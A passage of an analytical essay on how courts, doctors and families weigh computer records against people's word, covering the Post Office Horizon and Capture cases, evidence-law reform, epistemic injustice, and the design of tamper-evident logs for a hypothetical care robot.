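In July 2025 the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report, on the scandal's human impact and redress. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept up the fiction that its data was always accurate. He recommended that people who had accepted a fixed payment of £75,000 should be able to appeal for more, with their legal costs covered. The government accepted this recommendation in October 2025, according to the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters*.

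Under the same announcement, people who say they had a shortfall but have no ready evidence of it still need evidence that a Horizon shortfall more likely than not took place, although the Post Office may sometimes accept less than it otherwise would. The Post Office once used Horizon's records against sub-postmasters who could not disprove them, and some claimants now have difficulty getting compensation because the records are missing.

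By 30 September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid out about £1,731 million and settled 87% of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. It also set a deadline of 31 July 2027 for applications from people with Horizon convictions. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, calls the process slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers.

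### Narinder Aujla and the software before Horizon

Before Horizon, a Post Office program called Capture also showed shortfalls that may not have existed. Some branches used it between 1992 and 2000. The Post Office distributed it on floppy disks, and it ran on standalone computers.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, describes the case of Narinder Aujla, who ran the Caledonia Post Office in Dudley from 1991 to 1998. About a year after Capture was installed, the balance sheets began to show discrepancies. Aujla looked for mistakes that would explain them and found none. He made up the losses with his own money while they were small. When they grew too large, the Post Office's helpline told him to roll each loss over to the next week, and the total rose every time he did.

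Auditors visited Aujla in the autumn of 1996 and told him that £10,000 was missing. He said he did not know why. In March 1998 Wolverhampton Crown Court tried him on theft charges, convicted him on five counts and sentenced him to four months in prison. After his release the Post Office pursued him for the money, and he repaid it in instalments.

Aujla probably made his position worse by using his own money to balance the accounts in weeks when the errors were small. The records then no longer showed a run of unexplained losses that might have pointed to the software, and to an auditor, a large shortfall after weeks of balanced accounts looks more like theft. Aujla had no better explanation to offer, because the fault, if there was one, lay in a program he could not inspect.

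Before his trial, a computing consultancy, the MFC Partnership, had found several faults in Capture that users would not necessarily notice. Solicitors for another sub-postmaster, Patricia Owen, had commissioned its report in 1997, but she was still convicted of theft. Much later, the government hired the investigators Kroll, who found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls.

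Aujla applied to the CCRC in June 2025. In November 2026 it sent his case to the Court of Appeal because it saw a real possibility that the judges would find the prosecution an abuse of process and quash the conviction. He was the third person convicted in a Capture case to be referred, after Owen's referral in October 2025. Of the 40 applications the CCRC had received about pre-Horizon cases, it had turned down 21 and referred four, and it was still reviewing 12. Two applicants had withdrawn, and one case turned out to concern Horizon.

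The Post Office contested the Capture appeals, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026). Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office initially said it had no information about Capture, but quickly found reasons to oppose the first appeal. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation of the other software used before Horizon.

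Aujla's trial also suggests that bringing back section 69 might not prevent another Horizon. He was tried in March 1998, when section 69 was still in force. If the prosecution relied on Capture's figures, it should have had to show that the computer was working properly, yet he still went to prison. Prosecutors could apparently satisfy the old rule without anybody finding the faults that MFC had already described. The rule may have stopped some weaker cases, but a formal statement that a system works is reliable only if someone has checked the system thoroughly.

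### Arguments for keeping the presumption

Many prosecutions rely on computer evidence, including those for fraud, sexual offences and driving offences. In 2022 justice minister James Cartlidge defended the presumption that computers work correctly because it "has wide application and is rebuttable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). If prosecutors had to prove in every case that each device had worked, they would need a witness or certificate for thousands of records that nobody disputes. In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' procedural rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement, according to its *Minutes* (2026).

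That argument is strong for undisputed records but much weaker for disputed ones, which are far more likely to be wrong. The presumption treats both alike. Courts could require proof only after a defendant raises a real challenge, without expecting her to find the fault first. This would cost less than requiring proof for every record.

Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) gives the text of a rule of roughly this kind, which Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords as an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge it, and the presumption that the computer is right would be abolished. Under this rule, a speeding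 driver who merely disliked the result could not force the police to prove that every part of the camera worked, but a sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could probably make the Post Office show that Horizon worked.

Other countries already require more. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, read out comparisons the minister had sent him: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating it. He added that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". This is evidence against the claim that any requirement would be unworkable, but it is weaker evidence that the requirements catch faulty software, because a court can accept a certificate without checking whether it is accurate.

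Changing the burden of proof may also be useless without access to the system. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how somebody harmed by a glitch could make their case without "proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". In the Horizon litigation, the disclosure orders seem to have mattered at least as much as the burden of proof.

Solicitors Journal describes a scheme by the lawyer Alistair Kelman to make proof cheaper. An organisation that relies on computer records in court would have to supply seven standard statements about the system. Six would be audit reports that it kept up to date, so it would have to write only one for each case. The journal says the scheme would cost the public nothing, which seems optimistic, since government departments would have to prepare the statements too. But spreading the cost over many cases answers much of the objection about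 routine evidence.

Presuming that the computer is right can also be expensive. Beamish estimated that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon, and compensation has cost many times that. In August 2025 it emerged that a bug in the court service's own software in England and Wales had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden from view.

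### Recorded and software-generated evidence

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Its examples of generated evidence were accounting programs such as Horizon, automated fraud or plagiarism detection, and automated reports based on entries in devices such as the handhelds hospital staff use to log their dealings with patients. It wanted to exclude text messages, emails, digital photographs, video, breathalyser readouts and reports of what police extract from a mobile phone.

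The reason for the line is practical. Section 69 dates from 1984, and if Parliament brought it back unchanged, it could now cover every text message in a harassment case, even though the important question about a text message is usually who wrote it.

Breathalyser readouts fit badly on the list of exemptions. The device measures a breath sample and calculates a figure, which the prosecution asks the court to believe. Roth's test is whether anybody relies on the machine's own claim, so a breathalyser belongs with Horizon and not with a text message. The ministry may have exempted breathalysers because the police use so many of them. That is an argument about cost, and it would be clearer to defend the exemption on that ground.

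In Anna's case, the care robot's camera footage would be recorded evidence, and the entry "taken" would probably be generated evidence, because it is an automated report based on what a device detected. The signal that the lid opened at 16:00:12 is harder to classify. It is close to a plain recording, but it depends on the switch and the clock. If a carer were accused of stealing Anna's tablets, the date and time of each opening could matter more than the word "taken", and under the ministry's scheme the court might still presume that those dates and times were correct.

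Some respondents wanted a more thorough change. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, regard both section 69 and the presumption as outdated. Both were written for machines that stored records and printed documents, but police and prosecutors now use AI systems that output probabilities, for example to identify suspects. Knowing that such a system was "operating properly" is of little help to a court, because a face-matching program can work exactly as designed and still pick out the wrong person. The court would need to know how often that happens. Lawal and colleagues would put the burden on prosecutors and developers.

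### What the government has done since

The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its page a summary of the responses "in due course". Beamish suspected that ministers had set the subject aside as "too hard to deal with".

Meanwhile, in February 2026, Chakrabarti, Arbuthnot and Beamish proposed a first amendment in Parliament that would have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported it in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Another minister, Lord Stockwood, said that work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. In March, after meetings with the justice minister, Chakrabarti withdrew the revised version.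 Arbuthnot had the impression from these meetings that the minister meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules on 1 May 2026, subject to adjustments and to consultation with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The rules are meant to encourage prosecutors to comply with conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. For example, when a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate.

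Rules of that kind could help, for example, when somebody typed the wrong figure into a computer, because a prosecutor who had to prove the input might discover the error. But the sub-postmasters could have typed every figure correctly and still have seen a shortfall, because the errors arose inside the software. Unless the rules go further than the existing conditions, they won't solve that problem. Arbuthnot gave the minister the benefit of the doubt, but pointed out that her approach would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

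### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American rule-makers have considered requiring the party that offers a machine's output to show that it is reliable. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, before a jury hears an expert's opinion, a judge must check that it would help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A lawyer might avoid this check by presenting a program's conclusion with no expert to explain it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) lists such evidence and fake audio and video as the two challenges that AI creates for the courts.

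Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The party relying on a program would therefore have to show at the start that the program's data and methods were sound, whereas an English defendant has to find a reason to doubt them. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

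Rule 707 might still not have covered Horizon. It applies only to conclusions that would need an expert if a person gave them, and a court could decide that adding up a branch's transactions takes no expertise. It might not apply to Anna's log either, because any juror could guess "taken" from an open lid. The rule would be more likely to apply if the robot's software had analysed video of Anna's throat and concluded that she had swallowed.

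Supporters point out that defendants could use the rule too. The law firm Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of somebody accused of financial crime who wants to show the jury an AI-driven accounting analysis. She would know in advance what she had to prove. That is an advantage for a company with its own records, but a sub-postmaster would still have needed Horizon's data before any program could analyse it.

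Most of the objections concern the words "machine-generated". AAJ (2026), which represents American trial lawyers, argues that the committee set out to deal with machine learning, or systems that adapt as they process data, but chose a term that covers far more. It does not think the exemption for simple instruments solves this. Above the Law makes the same complaint, arguing that calculators and spreadsheets are also machines that generate numbers and that nobody can say where a "simple" instrument stops. Under a broad reading, lawyers could have to argue about the reliability of ordinary office software in routine cases, which is the expense the English presumption was meant to avoid.

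Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a better phrase, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The phrase would leave out stored emails and photographs, much as the British ministry wants to do, and focus on what the court is being asked to believe. Another objection is that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert could encourage lawyers not to use experts. Roth replied that courts already admit such evidence.

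The committee received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings before it met on 7 May 2026, according to the papers for that meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). It revised the text and kept the proposal for further study rather than sending the rule forward or publishing a new draft for comment. In its report to the June meeting of its parent body, the committee asked for no action. Rule 707 is therefore not in force, and an American litigant who wants to keep out a program's unexplained conclusion has to rely on existing rules.

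## Harms of believing the machine too readily or too little

The sub-postmasters wrongly accused on the basis of Horizon data lost money, work and sometimes their freedom. They also told the truth and were disbelieved because the computer's records contradicted them. Philosophers call one form of this wrong testimonial injustice, though they disagree about whether it can happen when a machine is believed over a person.

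### Disbelief as an injustice

In 2007 the British philosopher Miranda Fricker described a wrong that Kidd and Carel (2017), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, summarise as prejudice causing a hearer to give a speaker's word too little credibility. One of Fricker's examples comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects Tom Ripley of murder, but the dead man's father tells her that there is female intuition "and then there are facts". He discounts what she says because she is a woman. Fricker thinks this wrongs Marge as somebody capable of knowing things, whatever other harm it does her.

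Disbelieving an honest person is unjust if the evidence warrants believing her more. If the log is good and Anna often forgets, her daughter does her no wrong by concluding that Anna probably took the pill. But she would wrong Anna if she gave Anna's word too little weight or the log too much.

In the household where the grandchildren often open the pillbox, Anna's denial has a 24% chance of being right. A daughter who assumes that old people are forgetful might think Anna wrongly denies 30% of the pills she takes, when the true figure is 10%. She would then put the chance at 10%, and Fricker's account would apply to her mistake. Another daughter might judge Anna's memory correctly but trust a brochure that says the log is wrong on 5% of missed days, when it is really wrong on 30%. She would put the chance at 5%, lower than the first daughter's estimate, even though she has no prejudice against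 her mother.

Fricker did not generally count excess credibility as testimonial injustice, because she thought credibility is not scarce like money, so believing one person a great deal leaves just as much for everybody else. That is reasonable when people are talking about different things, but the daughter cannot believe both the log and the denial, so giving one too much credibility means giving the other too little. Jennifer Lackey makes a similar point about human speakers in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), arguing that a hearer can match a speaker's credibility to the evidence and still do her an injustice, for example by giving her rivals far more than they deserve. Gonzales Rose (2024), in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, applies the idea to criminal trials, where minority defendants suffer when prosecution witnesses get too much credibility.

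Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, trace the harm less to the hearer's attitude than to systems that nobody can inspect and that leave people no way to correct a mistake. They begin with prisoners and oppressed minorities but extend the argument to employees and university staff, since anyone subordinate to an organisation that uses such a system can suffer the harm. A clerk who cannot examine the accounting software could suffer it even if her manager respected her.

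Patrik Hummel thinks this kind of extension needs more care. In *Privilege Under Review* (2026), he argues that a doctor who discounts a patient through automation bias makes an epistemic mistake, but that it is not clearly an epistemic injustice unless prejudice or something similar caused it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice because the two daughters need different corrections. The prejudiced daughter has to think again about her mother, while the other needs better information about the robot.

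### Risk scores that outweigh what patients say

In July 2020 an American hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still in poor health. A doctor told her she might not realise how high some risk scores in her chart were. The scores came from NarxCare, software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. Pharmacies then refused to serve her too. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so changed nothing. *Wired* reported in 2021 that her scores were probably high because vets had prescribed controlled drugs for her dogs in her name.

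In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) uses the case to argue that a score can become a "marker of trustworthiness", a sign people use to decide whether to believe somebody. A doctor hardly needs such a sign when an X-ray shows a broken bone. Chronic pain often leaves nothing to see, so the doctor has to judge the patient's word, and a number that looks objective is very tempting. Pozzi thinks relying on the score is unjustified because the company will not reveal how it weights the factors behind it, so nobody can check it properly. The score also describes people who share certain features, and a particular patient may be an exception. Some of those features, such as a criminal record, count against racial minorities because American police arrest them more often.

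A high score does not strictly contradict a patient like Kathryn, because "People with records like yours often misuse opioids" and "I have never misused them" can both be true, unlike "taken" and "I did not take it." Part of the doctor's error was reading a prediction as a report of what Kathryn had done. A well-calibrated score would still be useful evidence, much as Anna's usual habits are evidence about today's pill. But it should prompt the doctor to ask Kathryn about her prescriptions, and one question about the dogs might have cleared up the mistake.

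Prejudice can also enter through the model. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department with suicidal thoughts. A model gives the patient low priority because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and it minimises the patient's reasons for needing help now. Staff who followed the model would be acting on a stereotype, even if they did not hold it themselves.

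Pozzi's critics mostly reply that doctors without software are no better. Thomas Burns argues in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains* that nobody can examine a doctor's biases as they stood on a particular day, while a well-made system stays the same and researchers can test it. He calls a system rigorous if people can question it at least as fully as they could question a person doing the same job. He accepts that current opioid scores may fail that test. A score almost certainly fails it if the company hides the weightings.

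Another critic, Gillett, objected that Pozzi idealises ordinary practice. Pozzi answered that human prejudice is common but that a bad score spreads further. A patient with a prejudiced doctor can sometimes find a different one, whereas the pharmacy already had Kathryn's score. That is a real difference, but an accurate score with the same reach could protect her from a series of prejudiced doctors.

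The decisive question, and Hummel's main test, is whether the score is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. He cites a 2021 study that compared one NarxCare measure with a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. The patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain, so the errors fell on people with a strong need for treatment. Hummel concludes that NarxCare causes epistemic injustice, because the people it overrules know something relevant that it gets wrong. This fits poorly with his own demand for evidence of prejudice, which inaccuracy alone would not meet. The unequal distribution of the errors is a better reason for his conclusion.

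### Doubting one's own memory

People whom others keep disbelieving may start to doubt themselves, and Fricker counted this loss of confidence among the harms of testimonial injustice. The drone experiments showed a small version of this harm. A robot that disagreed at random lowered the confidence of even the people who kept their answers.

An older experiment by the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) produced a much larger effect. Students typed letters on a computer after being warned never to touch the ALT key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing it. None of them had, but 69% signed a confession and 28% came to believe they were guilty. When students had typed fast and a supposed witness said she had seen them press the key, 65% believed they were guilty. When they had typed slowly and there was no witness, nobody did. The crash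 alone was therefore not enough to convince anyone, but it made a false accusation easier to accept.

If Anna really does forget one pill in three, she ought to trust her memory less, and the log has helped her. Self-doubt harms her only if her confidence falls further than her record justifies. Both experiments lasted a single session, so they are weak evidence about how a year with a robot that contradicts her would affect her.

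Always siding with the log could harm the family too, because Anna may stop mentioning when it looks wrong. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this kind of self-censorship "testimonial smothering". Without Anna's complaints, the family may not find out that a switch is faulty.

### Skills that fade

A person who relies on a machine may also lose the ability to notice its mistakes. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public opinion about medical AI, one participant worried that people would become less thorough with an AI's help. The best-known measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which looked only at examinations that doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before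 the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible polyps, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

That is a large drop for experienced specialists in so short a time, and fading skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, and the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients they examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones. But the result fits the plausible idea that doctors who expect a box to appear around a polyp search the rest of the screen less carefully.

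Anna's daughter could lose a skill in the same way. In the first month she counts the pills every Sunday, but by the sixth she only glances at the app. She may no longer remember how many tablets the pharmacy supplies or which ones Anna takes with food, and she would need to know both to work out from the box which account was right.

### "The system said so"

When a machine's report harms somebody, everyone involved may have a reason to think the decision was someone else's. In Kathryn's case, the doctor could point to the score. The company could say that its scores are meant to support a doctor's judgement, not replace it. The pharmacists could point to both. Pozzi quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who writes that institutions can exclude people's testimony "without anyone having to decide to do so". Some patients never learned that they had been refused because of a score, so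 they did not know what to dispute.

Another of Pozzi's critics, Nguyen, traces the problem to automation bias, which training could reduce. Pozzi replies that training would not be enough, because the law requires doctors to follow the programmes' recommendations. Her original paper describes a weaker duty. Thirteen states made medical staff consult the records, and elsewhere doctors checked them only in suspicious cases. A duty to look at a score still leaves the decision with the doctor. Incentives better explain why doctors defer to the scores. The authorities can take legal action against doctors whom they label overprescribers, so a doctor who believes a patient despite a high score takes a personal risk. Even a doctor without automation bias might therefore send her away and use the score as an excuse.

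Police face a similar temptation when facial recognition software suggests a suspect. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams that year on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in a Manhattan building. The software had compared a grainy security camera image with police photographs and suggested several men, including Williams. The woman then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams denied the accusation and spent more than two days in jail. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

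The software's match and the witness's identification of Williams were not independent evidence. The software looks for people who resemble the man on camera, so any innocent person it finds will tend to look like the culprit. A witness who then sees his photograph is more likely to pick him by mistake than to pick an innocent man whom detectives found another way, so her identification adds less evidence than it seems to. Williams's height and weight did not depend on the software's match, and anyone could have checked them before the arrest.

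Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, had a worse experience. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked her to a series of bank frauds after facial recognition software suggested her as a match, and she spent more than five months of 2025 in jail. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee, over a thousand miles away, when the frauds took place. The charges were dropped on Christmas Eve. In both cases, a true denial persuaded no one until another machine's records supported it. An innocent person who had left her phone at home and paid in cash would have had much more trouble clearing her name.

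### Robots in the hands of an abuser

The errors so far were accidents, but somebody who controls a household device can also make it mislead on purpose. Katie Winkle and Natasha Mulvihill's *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse* (2024) sets out a typology of how abusers might use robots. As *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) summarises it, an abuser could use a robot as an avatar or tool to act on the victim or watch her, or could hurt her by damaging a robot that she cherishes. According to the University of Bristol's *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm*, the typology covers possible future risks, mainly between partners, and could be relevant to social care. It is a tool for designers and does not measure how often such abuse happens.

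Abuse through ordinary technology is already common. In a representative survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults, 51% had experienced some form of it, according to *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, by the Australian regulator eSafety. Of those, 37% said it had happened in a current or former intimate relationship, or roughly one in five of all adults surveyed. eSafety adds that people can be slow to recognise such abuse when it works through everyday devices.

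A robot that keeps a log would give an abuser another way to gaslight someone, which means deliberately making her doubt her own memory or perception. Suppose that Anna's nephew manages the robot's account and wants the family to think that she can no longer live alone. He could delete some of the "taken" entries, or change the scheduled time in the app and let the robot correct her when she keeps to the old one. The Conversation's *Researcher* (2023) predicts that new technology will give abusers more opportunities for gaslighting.

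The nephew gains more by falsifying the robot's log than by lying to the family himself. If he said that Anna was missing her pills, it would be his word against hers, and the family might wonder about his motives. The edited log contains only his claim, but it looks like evidence from an independent source with no motive to lie. The robot would also repeat the claim to Anna every day, even when he was away. Her doctor, seeing a confused patient and a tidy record of missed doses, would have good reason to believe the record.

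### Ignoring a machine that is right

People can also do great harm by believing a human over an accurate machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a cargo Boeing were on course to collide above Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. An air traffic controller, working alone and unaware of this, told the crew to descend and misinformed them about which side the other aircraft was on. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

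The Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller rather than the collision-avoidance system. The rules and manuals of the time were unclear about which instruction took priority, and pilots spend their careers obeying controllers. But the system was measuring the other aircraft's position directly, while the controller was dividing his attention between two screens. Aviation authorities later made it explicit that pilots must follow the system when the two conflict.

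Sometimes people reject a reading because they do not like it. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, had students test their own saliva with a paper strip, supposedly for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others that they had the deficiency. Those with the bad news waited longer before accepting the result, were more likely to repeat the test and rated it less accurate. Repeating a test is reasonable, but a person who repeats only the unwelcome ones will catch false alarms and miss false reassurances.

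Anna might do the same with a log that lists three missed pills in a week, and her daughter might join her, because believing the log would mean accepting that her mother is getting worse. Sympathy for Anna could then leave her without medicine she needs. Hummel notes more generally that people can give unearned credibility to humans as well as machines, and that refusing to use an accurate system on the mere suspicion of injustice also has a downside for patients.

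People sometimes lie, and device data can expose them. Richard Dabate told police in Connecticut that a masked intruder had shot his wife, Connie, in December 2015, soon after she came home from the gym. Her Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, was still recording movement about an hour after his story implied she was shot. Dabate also said he had emailed his boss from the road, but the email was sent from the house's internet connection. A jury convicted him of murder in 2022. Either the wristband's clock or the email's record could have been wrong, but two unrelated systems are very unlikely to both err in a way that contradicts the same story.

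In a Wisconsin case, the same kind of evidence supported a person's denial. After the murder of Nicole VanderHeyden in 2016, police first arrested her boyfriend, Doug Detrie, who said he had been at home. DNA then led them to another man, George Burch. At his trial in 2018, Burch claimed that Detrie was the killer. Detrie's Fitbit had recorded only about a dozen steps during the hours in question, and the jury convicted Burch.

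A step count records the movement of the wristband, which Detrie could in principle have taken off. Burch's lawyers argued that the court should not have admitted the data without an expert to explain how the device worked. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this in 2021, reasoning that ordinary jurors understand a step counter. The data helped an innocent man, but the ruling would make it just as easy to use data from a faulty wristband against one. The verdict against Burch was safer than it would have been on the step count alone, because his DNA and his phone's location data also implicated him.

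## Records and procedures that help settle disputes

The Fitbit data in the Dabate and Burch murder cases were useful by luck, because the wristbands weren't designed to provide evidence. The maker of a care robot can plan for disputes. Whether Anna's family can find out what happened at 4 pm depends largely on what data the robot stores, who can change the data, who holds them and for how long. Each of these choices also affects the household's privacy.

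### Recording signals as well as conclusions

If a robot stores only the word "taken", the family can't check whether that is right. Storing the signal from the lid as well lets them see what the robot based the entry on. Other sensors would help with other questions.

| Question | Record that would help to answer it | What else the record reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Was the robot working at 4 pm? | A regular signal that it was switched on | Almost nothing |
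| Did the lid open? | The switch signal and its time | When somebody was in the kitchen |
| Did a pill leave the box? | The weight of the box before and after | Little more than the switch does |
| Who opened the box? | A camera image | Everyone in view and what they were doing |
| Did Anna swallow the pill? | Video, or a sensor inside the pill | Video shows her kitchen all day, and a sensor reports from inside her body |

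Weighing the pillbox seems to offer the most benefit for the least intrusion. In the household where the grandchildren often open the lid, the robot logged "taken" on 30% of the days when Anna missed her pill. If a scale cut that to 5%, the probability that she took the pill when the robot logs "taken" and she denies it would rise from 76% to 95%, without a camera in the kitchen. A camera would help most when the pill has left the box and the family cannot find it.

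The robot should also store the version of the rule it used to write each entry. A software update could change the meaning of "taken" from "the lid opened" to "the box got lighter", and someone comparing this month's entries with last year's would need to know that.

### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for robots, which would continuously log sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They wanted the law to require it, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, and called it "ethical" because they thought putting robots among people without one would be irresponsible.

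*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard with three types of record. The first identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person to contact. The second is an index that gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The third type, "robot data", has a date and time on each record and can hold sensor readings, the battery level, camera stills, sound clips, the user's commands and the robot's replies. It can also hold the position the software ordered a motor to take, the position the motor reached, and the robot's decisions with a reason for each.

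For Anna's pill, the useful records would be the switch signal, the decision "taken" with the reason "lid opened", and the sentence the robot later spoke to her daughter. By reading them in order, the daughter could find the step where a mistake occurred. The reason is the least reliable of these records, because the robot's software supplies it, and any explanation the software gives of its own behaviour may be wrong about the cause.

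The recorder also stores the time on the robot's clock beside its own, which would reveal a clock that was wrong after a power cut. Because the recorder writes its records in sequence, their order can also reveal a wrong time. In one of the draft's examples, a command stored between records timed at 8:40:38 and 8:40:40 carries the time 8:40:27. This is presumably a misprint, but an investigator who found it in a real log could tell that the time was wrong.

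However, the draft requires each robot data record to contain only the times, the size of the record and a checksum (a short code for detecting damaged data), so a robot could comply without recording anything it sensed or did. The draft also suggests recording movements and short-range sensors only once every two seconds, and the camera once every ten. If Anna takes two seconds to lift the pill to her mouth, the camera would catch her doing it about one time in five. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

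Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also hope that a robot could use its records to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they concede in a footnote that a robot reading its own recorder would break this one-way rule. A separate program could answer the question from a copy of the records without breaking the rule.

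### Who can change the record

A shared account can hide who made a change. In the film by Wang and colleagues, the robot cited a family account that almost anyone at home could have used. Viewers suspected children playing with the settings, a partner, relatives setting up their own reminders, the robot's developer and, in one case, an intruder who had exploited a weak password.

Wang and colleagues point out that relatives, carers and doctors may all have access to a household robot. Each should have their own user account, with permissions that fit their role. A pharmacist might change the schedule, for example, while Anna could attach a statement to any entry. Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry, so each correction should appear below the original with its author, time and reason.

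The draft standard's checksum would not protect such a history from Anna's scheming nephew. It is good enough to detect a damaged disk, but anybody who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. A stronger method is to link the entries together. For each entry, the software calculates a code called a cryptographic hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

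If the nephew changes Tuesday's entry, Tuesday's hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. He could still recalculate the whole chain if he controlled the robot. To guard against that, the robot could send its latest hash to the pharmacy every evening. The hash is a single number that reveals nothing useful about Anna, but if it didn't match the nephew's version, the family would know that somebody had changed the log.

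The chain protects an entry only from later changes. If a grandchild opened the lid and the robot logged "taken", the chain would preserve the mistake, and the family might believe the entry more readily because nobody could have tampered with it.

Anna should be able to see the history herself, since the person who manages the account may be the one misusing it. But a full history shows when each relative used the app, which could help a controlling relative keep track of the others. It may be enough to show changes and leave out who only opened the app.

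### Who keeps it and for how long

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robot Accident Investigation* that if only the manufacturer holds the records, a family has to rely on its goodwill after an accident. The sub-postmasters had a similar problem because their accuser or its supplier held the evidence about Horizon's bugs. But a company may also refuse to hand over data to protect its customers. Salvini and colleagues describe how Apple refused to unlock the iPhone of one of the killers in the 2015 San Bernardino attack, and Amazon refused in 2017 to give police the data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker.

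Anna could sensibly keep one copy of the robot's records at home and an encrypted copy with the company, which could open it only with her consent or a court order. Two copies are also harder to falsify, provided that nobody can change both. If the copies differ, either data has been lost or someone has tampered with the records.

The draft standard sets no minimum period for keeping records, and a full recorder overwrites its oldest records. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, which is enough when a crash ends the recording. A home robot keeps running after a dispute begins, so it may overwrite the evidence before the dispute is settled. If Anna challenges an entry, the robot should therefore save a separate copy of everything from that day.

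Images take up most of the storage. A camera image in one of the draft's examples is 307,200 characters, so saving one every ten seconds would take about 2.7 gigabytes a day and fill a 64-gigabyte card in about 24 days. Ten years of 4 pm lid records, at a few hundred characters each, would take about one megabyte. The records that invade Anna's privacy least also take the least space, so the robot could store lid signals and weights for years but delete images after a day or two unless somebody had raised a dispute.

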